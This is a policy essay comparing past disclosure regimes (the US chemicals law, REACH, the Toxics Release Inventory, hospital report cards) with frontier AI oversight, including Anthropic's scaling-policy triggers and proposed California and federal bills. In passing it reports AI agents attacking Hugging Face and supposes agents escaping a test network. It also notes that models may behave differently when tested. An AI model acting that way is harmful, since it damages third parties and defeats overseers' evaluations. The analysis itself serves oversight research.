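The US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 left about 62,000 chemicals on the market without requiring tests. To order tests, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) first had to show that a chemical might present an unreasonable risk, or that people or the environment were heavily exposed to it. The agency therefore often needed evidence that a chemical was dangerous before it could order tests to find out. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that a single testing rule could take two to ten years. By then the EPA had required tests of fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals.

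The act also gave companies a reason to avoid learning about risks, because they had to report evidence of a substantial risk to the EPA at once but mostly had no duty to look for it. Many did not report the evidence they already had. In the early 1990s, the EPA offered capped penalties to companies that searched their files, and it received more than 10,000 overdue reports. This suggests that a safe harbour could encourage companies to report AI incidents. However, companies in the EPA programme also knew that the agency could impose much larger fines on those that did not take part.

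In 1998 the EPA found that only 7% of about 2,800 widely used chemicals had a full set of basic safety tests and that 43% had none. It estimated that filling every gap would cost $427 million, about 0.2% of one year's sales by the hundred largest American chemical companies, so cost does not explain the lack of data.

In 2006, the European Union shifted the burden of proof to companies with a regulation called REACH. A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year has to register it with safety data, and larger quantities require more data. It cannot legally sell the substance without registering it, a rule known as "no data, no market". The US Congress moved partway towards this approach in 2016.

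| | US law of 1976 | EU law of 2006 | US reform of 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests on existing chemicals | EPA must first find a possible risk or heavy exposure | Company must supply data to stay on the market | EPA can order tests without first finding a risk |
| New chemicals | Company may start production after 90 days if the EPA does not act | Company must register before selling a tonne or more a year | EPA must reach a decision on the risk before production starts |
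| Output | Required tests for fewer than 200 older chemicals by 2005 | About 21,500 registered substances by the last deadline in 2018 | First ten risk evaluations largely complete after about four years |

The difference between 200 and 21,500 exaggerates the effect of REACH, because not every registered substance was newly tested. Many companies submitted old studies or data on similar chemicals. The European Chemicals Agency found important information missing from about three quarters of the registrations it checked in 2018, though it had deliberately picked ones that looked weak. Regulators also need to read the data companies submit, but the agency originally had to check only 5% of registrations. The EU later raised this to 20%.

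The European Commission estimated in 2003 that REACH, its proposed chemicals law, would directly cost the chemical industry about €2.3 billion over eleven years. It suggested the health benefits might be worth €50 billion over thirty years, but that figure rested on an assumption about how much disease chemicals cause. In 2009, the toxicologists Costanza Rovida and Thomas Hartung predicted that testing alone would cost €9.5 billion and use 54 million animals. The European Chemicals Agency thought their figures were far too high.

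The American reform shows how much a regulator's legal powers depend on its staff. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2023 that the EPA typically finished less than a tenth of its new chemical reviews within the 90-day limit, so a company with a safe new chemical may wait a long time for an answer.

### The Toxics Release Inventory

In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Two years later Congress required American factories to report how much they released each year of some 300 toxic chemicals. The EPA publishes the figures for each plant in the Toxics Release Inventory, but the law did not limit the releases.

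*Pollution as News* (Hamilton 1995) found that companies in the Toxics Release Inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day the first figures came out. *Information as Regulation* (Konar and Cohen 1997) found that the 40 companies whose shares fell most later cut their emissions more than others in their industries. Over roughly the next decade, reported releases of the chemicals on the original list fell by nearly half.

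It is harder to say how much of the fall was real. Companies mostly estimate their releases instead of measuring them. For *Are Toxics Release Inventory Reductions Real?* (1998), Thomas Natan and Catherine Miller contacted plants that had reported large reductions in waste, and traced much of the change to paperwork, such as new definitions of recycling. Plants also stop reporting a chemical when they use less than a set amount of it, so the figures omit their remaining releases. Lori Bennear estimated in 2008 that this could account for up to 40% of the reported decline in Massachusetts.

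Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared the inventory with readings from the EPA's air monitors, which did not always show the same drop. In many sets of real measurements, numbers starting with 1 are much more common than numbers starting with 9. For lead and nitric acid, the monitor readings followed this pattern but the companies' figures did not, which made those figures suspect.

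The inventory may not have caused even the real part of the fall. Congress tightened the limits on air pollution in 1990, and there are no comparable figures from before the inventory began.

A study of drinking water had a better design. Since the late 1990s, American water suppliers have had to report contaminants to their customers each year, but only the larger suppliers must mail the report to every household. Bennear and Sheila Olmstead (2008), in *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"*, used this difference to compare 517 suppliers in Massachusetts. The mailing requirement reduced violations of the water standards by 30% to 44%. Few customers can change their water supplier, so the improvement probably came from public pressure, or the fear of it.

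### Hospital report cards

New York State began publishing death rates after heart bypass surgery in 1990, first by hospital and soon by surgeon. Edward Hannan and colleagues reported in 1994 that the death rate, adjusted for how sick the patients were, fell from 4.17% to 2.45% between 1989 and 1992. The unadjusted rate fell about half as much.

The adjustment depended on what hospitals recorded about their patients. In *Report Cards on Cardiac Surgeons* (1995), Jesse Green and Neil Wintfeld found that the share of patients recorded as having chronic lung disease rose from 6.9% to 17.4% in two years. Better record-keeping probably explained some of the increase, but hospitals also benefited from making their patients look sicker.

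Surgeons could also protect their scores by avoiding patients who were likely to die. In a 1996 survey in Pennsylvania, which had similar report cards, 63% of heart surgeons said they had become less willing to operate on the most severely ill. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) compared elderly heart patients in the two states with those elsewhere. After the report cards were introduced, bypass operations went to healthier patients, while sicker patients did worse and cost more to treat. The paper concluded that the report cards had done net harm, at least in the short run.

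Eric Peterson and colleagues had reached a more favorable conclusion in 1998. They found that deaths after bypass surgery among elderly patients fell by 33% in New York and 19% nationally, with no sign that patients were finding it harder to get an operation. Dranove and colleagues' design is more convincing on this point because they followed heart-attack patients whether or not they had surgery, while death rates among surgical patients leave out anyone surgeons turned away.

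### The case against mandated disclosure

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014) that mandated disclosure usually fails. It works only if lawmakers choose the right information, companies supply it properly, and people read it, understand it and use it well. They think people hardly ever use disclosures this way, because they face far too many and lack the background to use them. Simplifying the documents does not help much, since a short summary of a complicated choice leaves out important details. Lawmakers still like disclosure because it costs the government little and offends few people, and when it fails they tend to require more of it.

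There is good evidence that people do not read what companies disclose. Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen tracked visitors to software companies' websites and found that only one or two shoppers in a thousand opened the licence agreement (*Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, 2014).

Some celebrated successes of disclosure have also not held up. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie reported in 2003 that hygiene grades in Los Angeles restaurant windows had cut hospital admissions for food poisoning by about 20%. But Daniel Ho and colleagues (2019) showed that a huge salmonella outbreak had struck southern California before the grades were introduced, so illness would have fallen anyway. The same drop appeared in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading.

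Ben-Shahar and Schneider write mainly about ordinary people making unfamiliar decisions. Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil find in *Full Disclosure* (2007) that disclosure works better when the information fits into decisions readers already make, and when companies can see that it has changed those decisions. Investors who read pollution figures come closer to meeting these conditions than patients who receive a table of hospital data in an emergency.

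Most readers of frontier AI documents are officials, researchers, journalists and business customers, so we can learn little about them from the finding about software licences. The point about lawmakers is more troubling, because California passed a disclosure law after its governor had vetoed a bill that also restricted releases. In the California report, Bommasani and colleagues cite pesticide rules, building codes and seat belts as successes, and all three involve requirements for the product as well as information about it.

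### How far the lessons apply to AI

Drug and chemical companies produced far more evidence when they could not sell their products without it. No American AI law sets such a condition. The obvious obstacle is speed. In 2002 the FDA's target for reviewing a new drug was ten months, and a developer may replace a frontier model more than once in that time. A condition on releasing models would therefore need tests that take days or weeks and officials ready to read the results.

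Drug law lets the maker of a generic drug show that its version is equivalent instead of repeating the original trials. A developer could similarly show that a slightly changed model behaves like one it has already tested. This is riskier for AI because a small change can make a model less reliable while barely changing its test scores, as happened with the models tuned to sound warmer.

Advance registration fits AI better. A developer could file a short description of each important safety test before running it, including the result that would count as a failure. This would take little time, tell outsiders which tests to ask about, and make it harder for the developer to run many versions of a test and publish only the best result. However, a developer can run a test privately on its own computers and register it only after seeing the result. A drug company can hardly do this, because its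 trials need doctors and patients. Registration would work much better if AI developers also had to keep logs that an auditor could inspect.

The Toxics Release Inventory would be far less informative without air monitors to check it against. Outside evaluators do some of this checking for AI, but an AI model, unlike a chemical, may behave differently when it is being tested.

Harm from AI is also harder to trace. A hospital knows which surgeon operated and whether the patient died, yet experts still disagree about whether report cards helped. A fraud victim rarely knows which model wrote the message, and there are no death rates to compare for a catastrophe that has never happened. AI disclosure therefore has to rely more on tests and near misses, which are easier for a company to influence. If a state published each developer's number of incidents, the developer that monitored its agents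 most closely might look the most dangerous, and the easiest way to improve its score would be to stop monitoring them. It would be fairer to stage harmless incidents at every company and compare how many each one detected.

Enforcement, at least, should be easier for AI. The FDA has to track thousands of trials run by companies, hospitals and universities, some of which no longer exist, while California has to track only a handful of large companies.

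## How evidence leads to decisions and accountability

Even a regulator that oversees only a few companies can have evidence of a problem and fail to act on it. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, its supervisors at the US Federal Reserve had 31 open findings against it, about three times as many as at similar banks. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that the supervisors had not made the bank fix its problems quickly enough. Disclosure leads to change only if someone understands the information, has the power to respond, and either has to respond or wants to.

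### Agreeing on the response in advance

A trigger, or if-then commitment, fixes the response to a finding in advance. If a town has decided to evacuate when the river reaches a certain height, its residents do not need to agree on how likely a flood is.

The same can work for AI, if the test is good enough. In the earlier example, a strict rule costs $10 billion and prevents a loss of $80 billion, so it is worth adopting when the probability of a real risk is above 12.5%. One legislator puts that probability at 30% and another at 2%. The weak test in the table detects 70% of real risks and gives a false alarm in 20% of harmless cases. The strong test detects 90% and gives a false alarm in 2%.

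| | Worried legislator | Sceptical legislator |
|---|---|---|
| Before any test | 30%: adopt the rule | 2%: don't |
| Weak test, alarm | 60%: adopt | 7%: don't |
| Weak test, no alarm | 14%: adopt | 0.8%: don't |
| Strong test, alarm | 95%: adopt | 48%: adopt |
| Strong test, no alarm | 4%: don't | 0.2%: don't |

The weak test changes neither legislator's mind, but with the strong test they agree on how to respond to either result. They can therefore vote for the trigger today while still disagreeing about the risk. The worried legislator puts the chance of an alarm at 28% and the sceptic puts it at 4%, so the sceptic expects to give up little by agreeing.

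### Why Anthropic dropped its pause commitments

Developers tried triggers before governments did. Holden Karnofsky, who worked out the idea with METR in 2023, recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that one goal was to create "forcing functions". If a company's own policy forbade training a more capable model without certain safeguards, its staff would have an urgent reason to build those safeguards.

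Anthropic adopted such a policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within months. One of the triggers in Anthropic's policy clearly worked. In May 2025, the company turned on stricter safeguards against biological and chemical weapons, including classifiers that block dangerous requests and answers. It did so as a precaution, without being certain that its models had crossed the threshold.

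In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the most demanding part of its safety policy. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the old policy required the company to stop training a model that reached a certain threshold unless it could be sure the model would be safe. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it makes no unconditional promise that Anthropic will follow its recommendations for the industry.

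Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. The first was that the thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous, and developers have more powerful models by the time such trials finish. The second reason was that the US government had moved slowly and prioritised competitiveness. The third was that one company might be unable to meet the highest requirements alone. The research organisation RAND had described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

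Anthropic also argued that a pause by one careful developer could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace of development. Anthropic could have nominally kept its promise by defining the future safeguards so loosely that it was sure to meet them, and it deserves some credit for not doing so.

Critics were more concerned that Anthropic had abandoned a promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the company had committed not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous, and asks how far it had benefited from people who relied on its promises. Employees may have joined because of them, and legislators may have thought a law less urgent. Karnofsky now considers the specific commitments a mistake and prefers ambitious goals, but Mowshowitz notes that Karnofsky was not at Anthropic when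 it made those commitments.

The argument about competitors is reasonable, but it applied equally in 2023, and a company that would pause only if its rivals did should have said so then. The argument also supports putting triggers into law, since a legal trigger would bind competitors too. Anthropic's own policy says that third-party oversight of all relevant developers would probably be the best way to carry out its recommendations.

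### The threshold Anthropic says it has met

One of the remaining thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company considers it met if AI could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" of progress. The second test has two parts:

- Anthropic must "observe or expect" capabilities to improve at twice the rate it would expect without much help from AI, and twice the fastest rate it has seen without that help over at least three generations of models.
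- It must be plausible that automated research is a substantial cause, so that the trend seems likely to speed up further.

Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. If a measure of effective computing power normally grows 9-fold in a year, it grows 81-fold in a year at the doubled rate.

In early November 2026, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. On 10 November it said it had now done so, judging by how fast its research was moving overall and by the models it expected to build, not by anything it had seen current models do. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that a day earlier the company had published a report on Claude Mythos 5.2 in which it said the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements can both be true because the report was about a single model,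 while the 10 November statement was about where the research is heading.

A trigger based on expectation gives Anthropic more time to prepare for what comes next than one that requires an observed doubling. But outsiders can check a measurement more easily than a forecast, and the wording leaves a lot of room for judgement. METR's estimates of the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the assumptions, so a developer could have defended either conclusion about whether the trigger had been met.

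Anthropic also judges itself, since its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and what to do about it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, need to approve a risk report only when Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that other developers pose similar risks anyway. Days before Anthropic's announcement, METR and Cotra (2026) had suggested in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company might have crossed the threshold.

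Meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to little. The policy lists ambitious security research, complete logs of Anthropic's AI development, checks on its models' behaviour and better attacks on its own safeguards. Many of these are goals in a separate roadmap, which the company describes as public targets rather than hard commitments. Anthropic must get an outside review of its risk report if the report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses this threshold, and the public version leaves out important information. Anthropic says its newest model has not crossed the threshold, so this duty may not apply yet.

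The policy requires a delay only if Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The requirement ends once the company no longer believes it has a significant lead. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. This was a substantial but voluntary step, and Anthropic could choose differently next time.

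Companies can also change the trigger itself. Anthropic issued four versions of its policy before February 2026 and five more between then and July, one of which revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. A company should correct a threshold that turns out to measure the wrong thing. But if it does so just as its models approach the threshold, outsiders can't easily tell whether it made the change because it learned something or because the old threshold was inconvenient.

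### Regulators who need the companies

A government could take over the judging, but it would need people who can do it. California sends its incident reports and summaries of internal risk to Cal OES, an agency that mostly deals with wildfires, earthquakes and floods. Britain's AI Security Institute is in a much better position, with an annual budget of about £66 million, far more than America's CAISI has. That budget is still less than 0.2% of the $56 billion or more that Anthropic planned to raise by selling about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

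A regulator short of experts tends to borrow them from the industry. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the certification work for the 737 MAX on its behalf. After two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, an international panel found that the agency had known too little about the flight-control software involved to assess it independently. The arrangement was legal and had worked for many earlier aircraft, which probably made it harder to see how much the agency had come to rely on Boeing.

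Money can create a similar dependence. The FDA gets nearly half of its budget from fees paid by the companies it regulates, and New York will fund its new AI office the same way. Fees spare taxpayers and give a regulator a steady income. But there are so few frontier developers that losing one could leave the office short of money, so its officials might hesitate to do anything that would drive one away.

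In August 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal law that tries to deal with these problems. It proposes permanent government examiners, modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks, with special authority to hire and pay experts. The examiners would check whether a developer follows its safety framework and, separately, whether the framework is good enough. Accredited private firms might later help with the first check, but the government would always do the second itself. The second check would close a gap in the Illinois law, which requires only the first.

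ARI would also rotate examiners between companies, limit their moves into jobs at the developers they examine, and pass private examiners' fees through a government fund. These precautions are sensible but would shrink an already small pool of candidates. Engineers who have to give up the chance to work at a leading developer may want very high salaries or may not apply. ARI expects the government to run short of capacity before competence, which seems optimistic when few officials have worked on a frontier model. Examiners can also find the right problems and still not insist on a remedy, as happened at Silicon Valley Bank.

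### Discoverable documents

Courts can act on evidence without a specialised regulator. Before an American civil trial, the parties exchange relevant documents in a process called discovery. Casper and colleagues argue that discovery can push developers to be more careful, provided the law also requires them to write the documents. They call this the 7D effect.

Suppose a developer has to assess whether its agents could escape a test network, and its engineers document that the agents could. If the company goes ahead without fixing the network and an agent escapes, a court can see from the record that the company knew of the risk, so fixing the network becomes the safer choice commercially as well. Casper and colleagues think that this incentive, together with letting courts compare developers' records, would start a race to the top.

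The argument depends on the duty to document, because without it the same threat of discovery encourages companies not to record dangers at all. Lawyers can still make a required assessment so bland that it would help nobody in court. The paper cites the Ford Pinto case and a guide that warns companies against putting dangers in writing. Both show that companies have reason to fear documents, but neither shows that companies behave more carefully when forced to write them.

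California's lawsuit against OpenAI may provide better evidence. The Los Angeles Times reported that the state sued on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Whether the attack was foreseeable depends largely on what OpenAI knew. The public already knows that the company had detected similar behaviour in the weeks before the attack. Discovery could show who saw those warnings, what they recommended and why the tests continued. It could also cover whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, which the outside investigators had agreed not to examine.

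Good records could also help OpenAI, and are probably its best defence if they show that its staff took the earlier behaviour seriously and had sound reasons to believe the network would hold. Other developers might keep fuller records if careful documentation protects OpenAI, but if the company loses mainly because it kept detailed logs, they will have a reason to keep fewer wherever the law allows.

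Lawsuits can bring out a great deal of evidence, but usually late. Minnesota's case against the cigarette makers, settled in 1998, made tens of millions of pages of internal documents public, more than thirty years after the US Surgeon General reported that smoking causes lung cancer. Many cases settle earlier, and a court may let the parties keep sensitive documents confidential, so the public may learn little from the case against OpenAI. Damages also deter a developer only up to the amount it can pay. A developer worth $500 billion cannot pay for a catastrophe that costs $2 trillion, so the threat of damages deters it no more than if the catastrophe cost just enough to bankrupt it.

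### Buyers, investors and voters

Anthropic announced in a prospectus for investors that it had met its research threshold. The company publishes risk reports only every three to six months. American securities law makes a company liable for materially misleading statements in a prospectus, and investors usually don't have to prove that it meant to deceive them. A law written to protect shareholders therefore led Anthropic to disclose important information about AI safety sooner than its safety policy would have required.

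But investors may not respond as a safety researcher would, since some readers see AI that speeds up research as a reason to buy the shares rather than as a danger. Mowshowitz's reading of the original October filing, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), describes AI that improves AI as Anthropic's core business plan and says the company expects to lose to its rivals without it.

Investors who did object could do little except sell their shares. One special share, held by a company the founders control, will carry 50.1% of the votes on most matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the directors, though Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust.

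Business customers have more influence because developers want to keep them, and they could refuse to buy a model that lacks a proper safety report. They have good reason to refuse over faults that would hurt their own business, such as data leaks, but less reason to pay for protection against a pandemic, because most of the victims would be other people.

Voters have had a more visible effect. On 7 December, the first day of California's new legislative session, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who had chaired the August hearing on the Hugging Face attack, introduced a bill to strengthen SB 53. Rob Bonta, the state's elected Attorney General, sponsors that bill and a second, stricter one. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *RTFB* that politicians would have considered the stricter bill far from acceptable a year earlier.

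### How much proof a government would need

Several proposals would let a government stop a dangerous model, but they differ in what officials would have to show and whether they would have to go to court first.

| Proposal | What the government could do | What it would have to show | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft federal bill | Ask a court to block a model | An imminent catastrophic risk | Circulated privately in Congress; leaked in October |
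| ARI's blueprint | Halt development, internal use or release at once; go to court within 72 hours to continue | "Substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm" | An advocacy group's proposal, not a bill |
| California AB 1 | Order a developer to suspend a model's training, use or release | That the risks are "too high", in its author's words | Introduced 7 December |
| California SB 27 | Limit the computing power spent on frontier research; delay internal use of models that automate it | That capabilities "outpace safety", in its author's words | Introduced 7 December |

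Politico published Anthropic's draft. The Next Web reported that safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress, partly because evaluators would not need a licence. Anthropic said that a passage overriding some state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite the passage.

Whether officials must go to court before or after ordering a halt could determine whether they act in time. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face over about five days. Officials who first had to persuade a judge might well have been too late, but under ARI's plan they could have ordered a halt the day they found out. Under either system, someone would have had to tell them about the attack.

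The word "imminent" suits an agent that is breaking into computers now, but automated research may become dangerous gradually, with no single day on which the harm is about to happen. If a judge took a catastrophic risk to mean a harm that is more likely than not, officials could rarely act in time. In the example of the two legislators, the strong test raises the sceptic's estimate only to 48%. On that reading, a judge who started out equally sceptical would refuse an order that the sceptical legislator would support.

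ARI's "substantial evidence" standard is probably easier to meet. In American administrative law, the phrase usually means evidence that a reasonable person might accept as adequate, which can be less than a balance of probabilities. The 1962 drug law uses the same phrase but requires a company to produce the evidence before selling a drug, whereas ARI's standard requires the government to produce it to stop the developer.

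A low standard of evidence makes sense for a short order. If a three-day halt costs $100 million and would prevent an $80 billion loss, it is worthwhile if the chance of that loss is at least one in 800. A longer halt needs better evidence, so it is reasonable for ARI to bring in a court as the order continues. But ARI also wants developers to stop work during any dispute over whether a safeguard is adequate. That could be a much broader power than the emergency order, depending on who may start a dispute.

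AB 1 would create an emergency power. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that the state would also assign independent evaluators to large developers and require those developers to assess severe threats both before using a model internally and before releasing it. Mowshowitz adds that the bill would lower the computing threshold to 10²⁵ operations, the European figure, and count self-improving AI as a catastrophic risk.

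SB 27 relies less on findings about a particular model. Developers would report every month how they divide their computing power among reducing risk, research and serving customers, and independent verifiers would check the figures. Cal OES could then cap the share for frontier research and set a minimum for reducing risk. A developer's best response might be to relabel some of its research as safety work, so the verifiers would need a clear definition of each category.

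Congress could prevent much of this. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, would create a federal framework and, for three years, override state laws that specifically regulate AI model development. Nobody had formally introduced it by early December. If it passed as written, it could conflict with the California bills, no matter how strong the evidence state officials had collected.

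The federal government may already be blocking model releases without a published standard. ARI wrote in August that the Trump administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". If so, a law that defines the test and involves a judge could protect developers better than the present arrangement.

### Too little regulation, or too much

Some people who want limits on AI object that legislatures pass disclosure rules instead. A legislature that has passed a transparency law can tell voters it has dealt with the problem, and California replaced a bill that banned unsafe releases with one, SB 53, that mostly requires documents. But legislators still sought limits after Governor Newsom signed SB 53. Within fifteen months, they had introduced three bills that proposed emergency shutdowns, caps on research and an outright moratorium.

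This is only weak evidence that disclosure laws lead to limits, because little of the information that changed legislators' minds came from disclosures under SB 53. They learned about the attack from Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI's voluntary account and outside investigators. The objection would be strongest against a federal law that required only disclosure and overrode stricter state laws, because disclosure would then replace limits.

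Opponents of regulation fear that disclosure inevitably leads to overreach, but Casper and colleagues' comparison with food labels suggests otherwise. They also think it precarious to argue for protecting a democracy from information. American manufacturers have had to list fat, sugar, salt and calories on most packaged food since the 1990s, and trans fats since 2006. In 2015, after years of research linking trans fats to heart disease, the FDA decided to remove their main artificial source from food. The evidence of harm was some of the strongest for any listed ingredient, and the FDA has not banned sugar or salt.

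The fear has some basis, though. Nearly all the documents that Casper and colleagues would require are about risks and precautions, and none is specifically about benefits. Officials who read only these could easily underestimate the benefits lost to a restriction. Mowshowitz supports SB 27 but says he would not have supported it a year earlier, because he would have worried that officials would apply such a law badly or too aggressively. He now thinks the danger is urgent enough to take that chance.

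ARI's blueprint includes some protection against overreach. No developer would face a penalty for a truthful disclosure alone, and the whole system would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. Congress's auditors would review each part before then. An expiry date forces legislators to look at the evidence again, but a deadlocked Congress could also let a working rule lapse.
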